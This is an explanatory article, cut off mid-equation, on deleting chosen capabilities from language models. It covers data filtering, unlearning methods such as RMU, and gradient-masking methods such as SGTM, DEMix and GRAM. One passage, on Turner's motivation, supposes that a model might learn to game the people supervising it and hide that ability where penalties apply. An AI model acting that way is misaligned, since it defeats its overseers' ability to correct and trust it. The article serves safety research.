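# Gradient Routing and Removable Modules for Deleting Chosen Capabilities from Language Models

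## Why removing a capability from a finished model is hard

A language model learns many abilities at once from its training text, and methods that use little compute to take one out afterwards tend to hide it without removing it. Gradient routing addresses this problem during training. The developer decides which parts of the network each training example may change, to gather a chosen capability, such as knowledge of virology, in a part that the developer can delete once training is over. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and later work has extended it to separate modules on a shared network.

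### Parameters, training and the parts of a transformer

A language model receives text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, of which there are millions in small research models and many billions in commercial ones. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them.

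For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how poor the model's prediction was. Language models normally use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network, to compute the gradient. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one per parameter, and it shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The program uses it to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Since any example can change any parameter, the developer does not know in advance which parameters will hold the model's knowledge of a subject such as virology.

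Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Each token has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through the stack, and each block adds its results to this vector. Within a block, attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately, expanding the vector into a larger set of hidden values, called neurons, and compressing the result. Some models, called mixtures of experts, have many of these sub-networks, or experts, in a layer, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token.

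Pretraining is a model's long first training run on a very large corpus. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further, usually on much less data. Ablation deletes chosen parameters, or sets them to zero, after training. Forget data are examples of an unwanted capability, and retain data are examples of everything the model should keep.

### Keeping the material out of training

Data filtering removes the forget data before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to exclude biology knowledge that serves as a research proxy for knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Their blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strict filter discarded all the flagged documents. A milder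 version used a small language model, trained as a classifier, to score the flagged documents and kept the ones scored as harmless.

The strict filter worked well by most measures. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted biology fell from 43% to 35%, excluding questions that a model could guess from the answer options alone. In a harder format, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, which is chance level. The average over four general benchmarks dropped by only about half a percentage point. The filtered models also withstood much longer fine-tuning on the unwanted material than models with safeguards added after training.

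The problem with filtering is inaccurate labels. A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are unwanted. On the broader of two test collections, the keyword blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had 98% recall and 44% precision, so more than half of what it caught was harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as the performance of a biology classifier, but they are for the blocklist alone. Discarding everything the blocklist caught removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

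Precision may well have been lower on the training corpus, since unwanted documents made up over a third of the test collection. When the researchers added the classifier and set it to discard only documents it scored above 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If that classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the strict filter threw away were harmless. A looser filter like this keeps more harmless text but may let more unwanted text through.

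Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues think building better filters is a tractable engineering problem, and their crude filter hardly lowered general benchmark scores. Shilov and colleagues are less optimistic: good labels are expensive at the scale of a pretraining corpus, harmful passages appear inside otherwise benign documents, and many concepts have both good and bad uses. They add that larger models learn more from each example, so a little mislabelled text could be enough to produce a dangerous ability. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for treating capability control as a goal of its own, also hold that filtering depends on finding almost every relevant document. If the developer misses too many, the remedy is to correct the corpus and train again.

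Filtering is also awkward when different users need different models, because each combination of capabilities requires its own filtered corpus and pretraining run. For example, a vaccine laboratory may need a model that knows virology, while a public chatbot may not need that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' compute contract for all their pretraining runs came to $476,000, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones.

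The filtered models could still answer questions about the unwanted biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Better labels would not fix this, and any method that removes stored knowledge but leaves reading comprehension intact will probably have the same limitation.

### Training the capability away

Post-hoc unlearning trains a finished model further until it performs badly on the forget data. It is attractive because it is cheaper than retraining. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that few people can afford to retrain a large model, and that finding everything in the corpus about a given subject is also hard. Unlearning needs only a sample of forget data and a sample of retain data. Most methods minimize a sum of two terms, one that damages performance on the forget data and one that protects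 performance on the retain data.

The crudest way to remove a capability is to run training in reverse, raising the loss on the forget data in the hope that the model will end up resembling one that never saw it. Yuan and colleagues object that nobody can predict how a model that never saw the data would behave. As a stand-in, they examined a model fine-tuned on facts about fictional authors, with some of the authors left out. When the model was asked about the missing authors, GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 74% of its answers as hallucinations.

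They therefore proposed a target that anyone can state exactly. Maximizing entropy, or MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens whenever it processes forget data. If the vocabulary has $K$ tokens, $p$ is the model's distribution and $U$ is the uniform one, the forget term is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, U) = \log K - H(p),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $U$, and $H(p)$ is the entropy, a measure of how undecided the prediction is. Making the left side small makes the entropy large. In the version that Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe, the ordinary cross-entropy loss on retain data is the protecting term.

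Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the inside of the network instead of its output. It trains the model so that forget data produce meaningless activations (the intermediate values in the residual stream) at a chosen layer. With $h_\theta$ for the activations of the model in training and $h_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the original, RMU minimizes

$$\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2 .$$

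Here $u$ is a random direction. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies it as a unit vector that the developer draws beforehand and keeps fixed. The number $c$ sets how far along $u$ the activations should go, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the protecting term.

RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also supplied the biology questions for the filtering study. Instead of a random direction, an early version used directions computed from pairs of prompts, one casting the model as a novice in a subject and the other as an expert. This version lowered a 7-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 1.5 points. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than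 chance, so by these tests the knowledge appeared to be almost gone.

Lee and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning on the data a model was meant to forget can undo current unlearning methods, and they ran an experiment that helps explain why. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and a second, the "oracle", on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly, which is the best result an unlearning method that targets outputs could achieve. When both models were then trained on Korean text, the bilingual one learned the language much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and copied the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. All three had behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must have come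 from what remained in the bilingual model's parameters. A parallel experiment on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, had the same result.

Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

Post-hoc unlearning can be made more robust. Lee and colleagues also show that training a fresh network to imitate an unlearned model passes on the wanted behaviour without most of the hidden ability. A variant that takes less compute, which partly scrambles the unlearned model and then repairs it, matched the robustness of perfect data filtering on their small test tasks with 60–80% of the compute of retraining. This still takes a large fraction of the compute of a pretraining run, which removes much of unlearning's appeal.

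### Storing the capability where it can be deleted

Cloud and colleagues note that earlier attempts to find an unwanted ability in a model's parameters and cut it out did not last, because the models could relearn the pruned concept very quickly. They suggest that identifying the exact sub-network behind a task may be too difficult once training is over.

Gradient routing avoids the search because the developer designates parameters for the capability before training starts. These may be neurons, attention heads or whole modules. During training, a mask on the gradients steers what the model learns from forget data into these parameters. After training, the developer ablates them. Turner (2024), who supervised the paper *Gradient Routing*, described the strategy in a short talk of the same name: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." Localization is the degree to which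 the capability depends only on the designated parameters.

| | Data filtering | Post-hoc unlearning | Localization and ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of intervention | Before pretraining | After training | During pretraining, with deletion at the end |
| Labels | Almost all forget data in the corpus | A small sample | Some of the forget data; tolerates gaps better than filtering |
| Fate of the capability | Never learned | Learned, then suppressed | Learned in a known place, then deleted |
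| Cost of several versions | One pretraining run for each | One pretraining run, then a separate unlearned copy for each | One pretraining run for all |
| Main weakness | Labelling errors | Returns after brief fine-tuning | Shared computation; needs a decision before training |

Localizing a capability during training is useful mainly because labels are imperfect, though it also helps a developer who wants several versions of the model. A developer who could label every forget example correctly and wanted only one version could filter those examples out of the training data instead.

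The method requires developers to choose the capability before pretraining, so it can't help with one that becomes a concern only after the model is trained. It also struggles with entanglement, where the computation behind an unwanted capability overlaps with the computation behind a wanted one. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that when the overlap is large, clean separation may be impossible with any method, including filtering.

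### What removable capabilities would be for

The most developed proposal is for a company to delete the part of a model that holds dual-use knowledge before publishing the model's weights. Dual-use knowledge is useful for both protection and attack. For example, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with what a weapons programme needs, and the knowledge needed to defend computer networks overlaps with what attackers need.

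A company that keeps its model's weights private could leave a removable module in place for some customers. Roland and colleagues describe this as access control. A single trained model would have several removable modules, and an approved laboratory would get the virology module while the general public would not. Each module can be turned on or off independently, so four modules would in principle give sixteen versions of the model from one pretraining run.

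Turner has a more ambitious use in mind. A model that learns to help with machine-learning research may also learn to model human psychology, because doing so helps it predict text. Developers might want the research help without an assistant that can work out how to game the people supervising it. Penalizing the unwanted ability could leave it intact and only make the model unwilling to show it in the situations where the penalty applied, so Turner prefers to confine the ability and delete it. His language-model demonstration, though, concerned children's stories about trees. Removing a competence such as persuasion, hacking or strategic planning would go well beyond this, because most of the experiments so far measure knowledge of a subject.

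All of these uses depend partly on whether deleting the designated parameters deletes the skill. A model may do badly after the deletion because the ability is gone, or because the deletion broke one route to an ability that the remaining parameters still largely support, as in the bilingual model that had stopped displaying its ability in Korean.

It is also unclear whether the separation holds as models grow. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so unlabelled forget data might do more harm in them. Shilov and colleagues instead found that as models grew, less of what the models learned from unlabelled forget data ended up outside the designated parameters, but they tested this only on models with 8 to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues found that the separation held in models with up to 5 billion parameters, but every training example in those runs was accurately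 labelled, and they say they have not checked whether the trend continues in frontier-scale models.

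## How gradient masks decide which parameters learn from which data

Gradient routing leaves the model's prediction alone: the whole model processes every example, and only the learning is selective.

### The weighted backward pass

Cloud and colleagues define the method on a model's computational graph. Every intermediate value in the calculation is a node in this graph, and an edge runs from a value $v$ to a value $u$ if the program computes $u$ directly from $v$. The loss is the last node. To find the derivative of the loss with respect to $v$, ordinary backpropagation adds up one term for each such $u$: the effect of $u$ on the loss, multiplied by the effect of $v$ on $u$. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a further weight, $\alpha$:

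$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\; \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\; \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

Here $L(z_i)$ is the loss on training example $i$, the tildes mark the altered derivatives, and the children of $v$ are the values computed directly from it. The calculation starts at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works backwards.

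The developer chooses the weights and can vary them between examples. If they are all 1, the formula gives ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along an edge, so the parameters behind that edge learn nothing from the example through it. A weight between 0 and 1 slows learning, and a negative weight reverses it, pushing parameters in the direction that raises the loss. The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, does not need to be modified.

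Cloud and colleagues mask the outputs of only a few layers and give every example in a group, such as the forget data, the same mask, because choosing a separate weight for every edge and every example would take a great deal of memory. Masking adds one multiplication per masked value, which is negligible compared with the model's matrix multiplications.

In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the intervention takes one line of code:

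```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The variable `act` holds the output of a layer, and `mask` holds the weight for each number in that output. The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. In the forward pass, the two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask is, so the next layer receives the same input as in ordinary training. In the backward pass, the derivative of the second term is zero, so the derivative of `x` with respect to `act` is `mask`.

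### An illustration with two parameters

A made-up model with output $r + f$ shows how this affects deletion. Here $r$ stands for the parameters the developer will keep and $f$ for the designated parameters. One forget example has a target of 2, and the loss is the squared error $(r + f - 2)^2$. Both parameters start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.25.

The derivative of the loss with respect to either parameter is $2(r + f - 2)$, which is $-4$ at the start. An ordinary training step subtracts 0.25 times this from each parameter, giving $r = f = 1$. The output is now 2, the target. If the developer deletes $f$, the output is still 1, so half the skill remains.

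Now suppose that a mask blocks the gradient to $r$. The first step gives $f = 1$ and leaves $r$ at 0. The output is then 1 and the derivative is $-2$, so the second step raises $f$ to 1.5. Deleting $f$ brings the output to 0, so none of the skill remains. The routed model also learns more slowly, because only one of its two parameters is updated.

In real networks, forget and retain examples usually need many of the same intermediate results. Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on images, where they could check directly what each part of a network had stored.

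### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

One gradient routing experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. The encoder turned each handwritten digit image from MNIST, a standard collection, into 32 numbers, and the decoder turned those numbers back into an image. During training, a mask let the digits 0–4 update the encoder only through the first 16 numbers and the digits 5–9 only through the other 16. The loss also included an L1 penalty on large values in the code and a penalty on correlation between its two halves.

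To test whether the two halves of the code were separate, the researchers trained two more decoders, which they call certificates. Good reconstructions from the main decoder would not prove separation, because it reads the whole code. Each certificate was trained to reconstruct all ten digits from only one half, without changing the encoder. If a certificate fails on a digit even after training on it, its half probably contains little information about that digit.

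The certificate for the second half reconstructed 5–9 well and produced nearly the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. Its average error per pixel under several training schemes shows what was responsible:

| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
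| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Digits 5–9 only, with a weaker L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Routing produced a useful split only with the penalties. The fifth row matters more for capability removal in general, because removing the data did not remove the ability. An autoencoder that had never seen the digits 0–4 still produced a code from which a certificate could reconstruct them as well as the other digits, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. The code needed additional pressure to become specific to the digits the autoencoder was trained on.

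Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that splitting digits in this way is "unnatural" for a network and requires heavy regularization. The reconstructions contrasted less strikingly outside the settings chosen for the main result, but the error was still higher on the excluded digits over a wide range of settings. When they also split the internal representation of a 100-class image classifier, its accuracy fell considerably. Brief tests suggested that routing rather than the penalty caused the drop.

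### One direction for California

Cloud and colleagues then trained a 20-layer transformer language model with 303 million parameters on educational web text. Whenever the next token was " California", with its leading space, they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 on all but one dimension of the residual stream. As a result, learning to predict that token mainly changed the weights that write to the unblocked dimension.

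After training, the researchers ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its output vector lined up with this dimension. " California" came first, followed by other forms of the word, then Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. Sacramento and Los were also in the first ten. The top 300 included Berkeley, Schwarzenegger and almonds, along with some tokens that have no obvious connection, such as "timeout" and "villain". The related tokens ranked highly even though the researchers had routed only " California".

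Adding $-30$ to this dimension after layer 10 during text generation also steered the model. Of the five steered samples printed in the paper, four mention California and cover subjects such as wine and farming, while the fifth is about the vagus nerve.

This experiment tested steering rather than deletion, but the ranking suggests that a narrow subject may be hard to delete on its own. A dimension the developer sets aside for California also picks up other American states, so removing it might damage the model's handling of Oregon. This spread is useful when the labels cover only part of the unwanted capability, but the developer doesn't control how far it extends.

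### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues developed a three-stage procedure, called Expand, Route, Ablate, for removing a capability from a language model. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget data were the roughly one-fifth of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland.

In the first stage, the researchers added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers, and these became the designated parameters.

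In the second stage, the model trains from scratch on all the stories. For tokens typical of the forget stories, the mask lets the gradient through to the new neurons but reduces or reverses it in the original neurons of the same layers. The mask's strength depends on how much more often a token occurs in forget stories than in retain stories. The token " tree" occurred about 100 times per 10,000 tokens in the forget stories and never in the retain stories, so it received the strongest mask, with a weight of $-0.75$ on the original neurons. A common word such as "the" received a weight of about 1, which is ordinary training. The token " bird" was roughly four times as frequent in forget stories and received a weight between these two.

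The third stage deletes the added neurons. This also harms ordinary storytelling somewhat, because retain stories trained the whole network, including those neurons. To repair the damage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps. Performance on retain stories was still worse than under the other methods, and it declined further as they routed more data.

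A control model went through the same expansion, deletion and repair without routing. Deleting its extra neurons barely changed the loss, so the effect in the main experiment came from routing, not from deletion alone.

The negative weights train the original neurons to make words like "tree" less likely while the new neurons learn to make them more likely, so deleting the new neurons might leave a model that merely avoids certain words. Cloud and colleagues made a preliminary check for this by comparing their model with one trained without any forget stories. On average, their model did worse than the comparison model on the forget tokens they had not routed and better on the ones they had. A model that merely avoided the routed words would have shown the opposite pattern.

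The results look less favorable in sample stories from larger training runs. When the prompt introduced a big oak tree, the model that had never read about trees wrote fluently but treated the oak as a person. In one story, he was called Bob and went shopping for thread. The ablated model wrote broken sentences, such as "The squirrels sat squirrels on the branch", though it was mostly fluent when the prompt concerned a kind girl called Lily. Two samples of each kind are weak evidence, but the ablated model seems to have trouble writing coherently about trees, while the other model seems only to lack knowledge of them. The ablated model's mention of squirrels and branches also suggests that some associations with trees survived outside the deleted neurons.

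The developer must choose which tokens to route, which layers to expand, how many neurons to add and what weights to use in the mask. Cloud and colleagues report that results are sensitive to these choices, and they compare making them to designing a network architecture, where small trial runs are the main guide. When they tried attention heads as the designated parameters, deletion harmed performance on retain data too much. They also routed each token without regard to its neighbours, which worked when the subject was trees but may not work for a subject whose words are harmless individually.

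### What the remaining parameters come to rely on

Deletion can damage wanted abilities even when the masks work as intended. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) showed this in *Memorization Sinks* with a strict form of gradient masking. They wanted to remove passages that a model had memorized because they appeared repeatedly in the training data. One set of MLP neurons learned only from repeated passages, and the rest learned only from text that appeared once.

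The masked model generalized worse than an ordinary one, even with all its neurons in place, because the general neurons had received no training signal from the repeated passages, which were otherwise useful text. Removing the other neurons made the model even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, and proved that in a simplified linear network, deletion does not recover the model that training without the memorized example would have produced.

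The two-parameter model shows how this happens. Suppose routed training has brought $f$ to 1.5, and a retain example also needs an output of 2 but may update only $r$. The forward pass still includes $f$, so the error is 0.5 and training stops once $r$ reaches 0.5. When the developer deletes $f$, the output for the retain example drops to 0.5. The mask kept the forget data from updating $r$, but the retain data trained $r$ to a value that gives the right output only when $f$ is present.

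Ghosal and colleagues' conclusion that gradient masking is impractical goes too far when applied to subject knowledge, because their unwanted passages were ordinary text that the general neurons needed. But the dependence they describe could arise in any method that runs the whole network on retain data. Cloud and colleagues address the same kind of damage by briefly repairing the network after deletion.

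### Selective Gradient Masking

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, addresses this problem by changing the forward pass for some of the retain data. It designates certain attention heads and MLP neurons in every transformer block. It sorts the training data into labelled forget data, labelled retain data and unlabelled data, and treats each differently.

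| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Do designated parameters learn? | Do other parameters learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Whole model | Gradients of the other parameters set to zero | Yes | No |
| Labelled retain data | Designated parameters set to zero | Ordinary | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled data | Whole model | Ordinary | Yes | Yes |

On labelled forget data, the model predicts with all its parameters, but training updates only the designated ones. On labelled retain data, the model runs with the designated parameters set to zero, as it will after deletion, so training must fit the data using the other parameters alone. In the two-parameter model, this would mean setting $f$ to zero on the retain example, and training would then raise $r$ to 2. The designated parameters learn nothing from retain data because a designated neuron outputs zero and its outgoing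 weights are also zero, so no gradient reaches it.

Unlabelled data update all of the model's parameters, as in ordinary training. This category includes every example whose label is uncertain, and in practice it is by far the largest. Shilov and colleagues put only a tenth to a quarter of the retain data in the labelled group. Some forget examples will inevitably be unlabelled, and the method depends on the model still storing most of what it learns from them in the designated parameters.

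Unlike Expand, Route, Ablate, the procedure has no round of fine-tuning on retain data after the ablation.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

SGTM also places its mask differently. Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of activations. Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient in the usual way and then set to zero the gradients of the parameters that should not change, just before the optimizer acts. The two may sound equivalent, but an MLP layer shows why they are not. The layer takes an input $x$, computes its hidden neurons $h$, and produces an output $y$:

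$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2 h + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

Suppose a forget example comes up and the developer masks the gradient at the ordinary neurons in $h$. This protects the rows of $W_1$ that feed those neurons. It does not protect $W_2$, whose gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\, h^{\top}.$$

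This expression contains the gradient at $y$, which backpropagation computes before it reaches the mask, and the values of $h$ from the forward pass, which the mask leaves unchanged. The forget example therefore updates all of $W_2$, including the weights that the ordinary neurons use and that will survive deletion. $W_2$ is as large as $W_1$, so forget data can update about half the layer's weights. The same happens to the output weights of an attention layer. Cloud and colleagues also left whole layers unmasked, and those layers could learn freely from forget data.

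The activation mask also disrupts learning in earlier layers, because it removes every ordinary neuron's contribution to the gradient passing back through $h$. Some gradient still bypasses the layer through the residual stream, but earlier layers no longer receive the true gradient of the loss. This distorts the updates even to their designated parameters, which are supposed to learn from this example. Masking the parameter gradients avoids both problems, because the mask is applied after backpropagation and covers $W_2$ as well as $W_1$.

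Shilov and colleagues compared how well the variants removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. With activation masks, the model finished training with about the same losses as a model trained on filtered data had a fifth of the way through its training. They also tested a version of SGTM that let all data update the second MLP matrix and the attention output weights. It did slightly better than full SGTM on retain data but removed less biology at any given level of general performance, as expected from the leak through $W_2$.

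The comparison may understate what the older method can do. Its activation masks were tested there with weights of zero, whereas Cloud and colleagues had used negative weights and tuned them token by token. Still, the argument about $W_2$ is algebraic and does not depend on tuning.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In the main test of SGTM on real text, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They assigned each article to the category that scored highest in Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They used the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, as forget data. They used a random tenth of the remaining articles as labelled retain data and treated the rest as unlabelled. In each transformer block, they designated 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons.

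Articles on medicine or chemistry can contain a lot of biology, so the researchers compared SGTM with both a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the other models, so they trained on more text from the remaining subjects.

Deletion can also make certain words so improbable that the loss becomes very high, even if the model has lost little knowledge. To guard against this, the researchers adjusted the output of every finished model, including the filtered ones, by training one correction for each token in the vocabulary. They then measured the loss on biology, neighbouring sciences and general subjects such as culture, geography and history.

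A model that is poor at everything will also have a high loss on biology, so Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints from each training run at the same loss on retain data. At every such level, the SGTM model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model, whether retain performance was measured on general subjects or on the neighbouring sciences. The final SGTM model was slightly worse on general subjects than a model trained on all the data, by an amount equivalent to losing 5 or 6% of the training compute.

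Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. On biology, it would need about 1% of its full training compute to match SGTM, 5% to match the weak filter and 4% to match the strict one. All three methods therefore removed most of the measurable biology ability, and SGTM's advantage on biology alone was small. Shilov and colleagues concede that these figures might make filtering look practical, but argue that loss is only a proxy for ability and that the data a filter misses matter more in larger models.

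The case for SGTM is stronger in the neighbouring sciences. An unfiltered model would need 62% of its compute to match SGTM's loss on these subjects, compared with 93% to match the weak filter's and 33% to match the strict filter's. SGTM kept much of the medicine and chemistry knowledge that strict filtering removed, but retained less biology knowledge than weak filtering did.

The increase in biology loss was spread over many tokens, not caused by a few extreme failures. The same experiment with articles on the military and warfare gave similar results. But the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge, so all these results concern prediction loss.

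The SGTM model was already poor at biology before deletion. An unfiltered model would have matched its biology loss with 15% of the compute. The labelled biology articles could update only one attention head and 64 neurons per block, and these evidently could not learn the subject well. The main result is therefore due as much to preventing learning as to removing what the model had learned.

This would be a problem only for a company that also wants a version that knows biology for approved users. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser configuration with 256 designated neurons per block. It also let biology articles update the second MLP matrix and the token embeddings (the input vectors that represent each token). The model's biology loss corresponded to 70% of the unfiltered model's compute before deletion and 12% after. The model had learned far more biology, but more also remained after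 deletion than with either filter.

### Memorized passages and corrupted data

Ghosal and colleagues proposed memorization sinks to address the faults they found in gradient masking. The method aims to delete particular passages that a model can recite while keeping the general ability that training on those passages helped produce.

In each MLP layer, some neurons are shared and process every passage. The others form a pool of sinks. Each passage's identifying number determines which sinks are active when the model processes it, and the rest of the pool is switched off. In the main small-scale tests, 70% of the neurons were shared, and each passage activated 30% of the pool. After training, the developer removes the entire pool.

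The shared neurons can still memorize a passage under this scheme. Ghosal and colleagues rely on the fact that details peculiar to one passage tend to fade when the model trains on others, while patterns common to many passages get stronger. A passage's sinks are active less often than the shared neurons, so other text disturbs them less and the memorized detail builds up there. Switching the sinks on and off also prevents the shared neurons from depending on any of them.

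One test repeated 100 children's stories 128 times among 20,000 others. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. Removing the sinks from a model trained with them left its loss on those stories at about two-thirds of what a model that had not memorized them would have, and its performance on new stories was close to the ordinary model's. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. By this measure, a good part of the memorization remained.

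The method also has a labelling problem, because every copy of a passage must carry the same number. It tolerated numbering errors in up to 10% of the repetitions but worked much worse at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues suggest numbering by topic instead of by passage, which would bring the method closer to capability removal, but they did not test this. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) cites their work alongside studies of copyright and data-protection law, areas where a developer may need to remove particular texts.

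Redirection for Erasing Memory, by Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), applies to classifiers that have already been trained on corrupted data, when the developer has found only some of the corrupted examples. The developer adds new parameters to the classifier and continues training in a way that redirects the influence of the corrupted data into them, including the influence of examples not yet found. The developer then removes the new parameters. Unlike gradient routing, this method does not require a decision before pretraining, but moving the effects of corrupted examples out of a classifier is a narrower task than moving a language model's knowledge of a subject.

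## Separate modules attached to a shared core

SGTM sets aside a few neurons and attention heads inside an ordinary network, and its main tests involved removing one subject at a time. A developer who wants to keep or delete several subjects independently can give each one its own module. These designs differ mainly in how much of the network the subjects share.

### One expert for each domain

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, built a language model with a separate expert for each of eight domains of text, including court opinions, medical papers, product reviews and Reddit comments. In every transformer block they replaced the MLP with eight experts of equal size, and a document's domain label decided which expert processed it. Training on a court opinion updated the legal expert, along with the attention layers and token embeddings that all domains shared, but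 not the other experts. Cloud and colleagues point out that DEMix can route data only between whole modules, while gradient routing can target single neurons or parameters in any architecture.

To test removal, the researchers switched off one expert at a time and measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, on that expert's domain. Average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5, about five-sixths of the way to the 30.6 of models never trained on the domain. In six of the eight domains, the model without the expert did better than one never trained on the domain. On medical papers, for example, the first had a perplexity of 18.6 and the second 21.9. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee forgetting, because text from every domain had trained the shared attention layers and embeddings.

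DEMix has another weakness when the domains differ in size. An MLP stores facts about a subject, but it also helps with the grammar, common words and general knowledge that every subject needs. Since DEMix has no MLP shared by all domains, each expert has to learn these from its own domain's text. This caused little trouble in 2021 because the researchers gave every expert the same amount of data and assumed that each domain had enough. But text on a dangerous subject usually makes up a very small part of a training corpus.

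### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measured this weakness with the compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary transformer trained on all the data. The ratio is the fraction of the baseline's training it took to reach the tested model's loss. For example, if the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and reaches the tested model's final loss on virology text at step 6,000, the tested model's compute ratio on virology is 0.6.

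To find the matching step, the researchers recorded the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to it for each domain:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the training step, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. The curve continues beyond the last step, so a model that outperforms the baseline has a ratio above 1.

The ratio allows comparison across domains and model sizes, but it can make a modest difference in loss look large because loss falls slowly late in training. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and $s_0$ negligible, a model with a ratio of 0.5 would have a loss about 7% higher than the baseline's.

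The ratio for a forgotten domain is rarely near 0, because models learn part of the domain from general text. A model that has never read a virology paper can still predict the ordinary English in one, and it will have learned some biology from other text. The sensible target for a deletion method is therefore the ratio of a model trained on data with the domain filtered out.

In a test on children's stories, DEMix had a ratio of 0.25 on general stories, 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to retain, and 0.26 on forgotten topics, so it did no better on a topic with the relevant expert than without it. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core, which meant each small expert had to learn basic language from a few stories. This explains the result on retained topics better than the result on general stories, since the general expert learned from 44 of the 48 topics.

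### How GRAM trains its modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues presented in July 2026, keep one large MLP for all text and add small modules beside it. Each transformer block has a core MLP and one auxiliary module for each subject the developer may want to remove. In the main tests on real text, a module had a tenth as many hidden neurons as the core MLP. The output of the combined layer is a sum:

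$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

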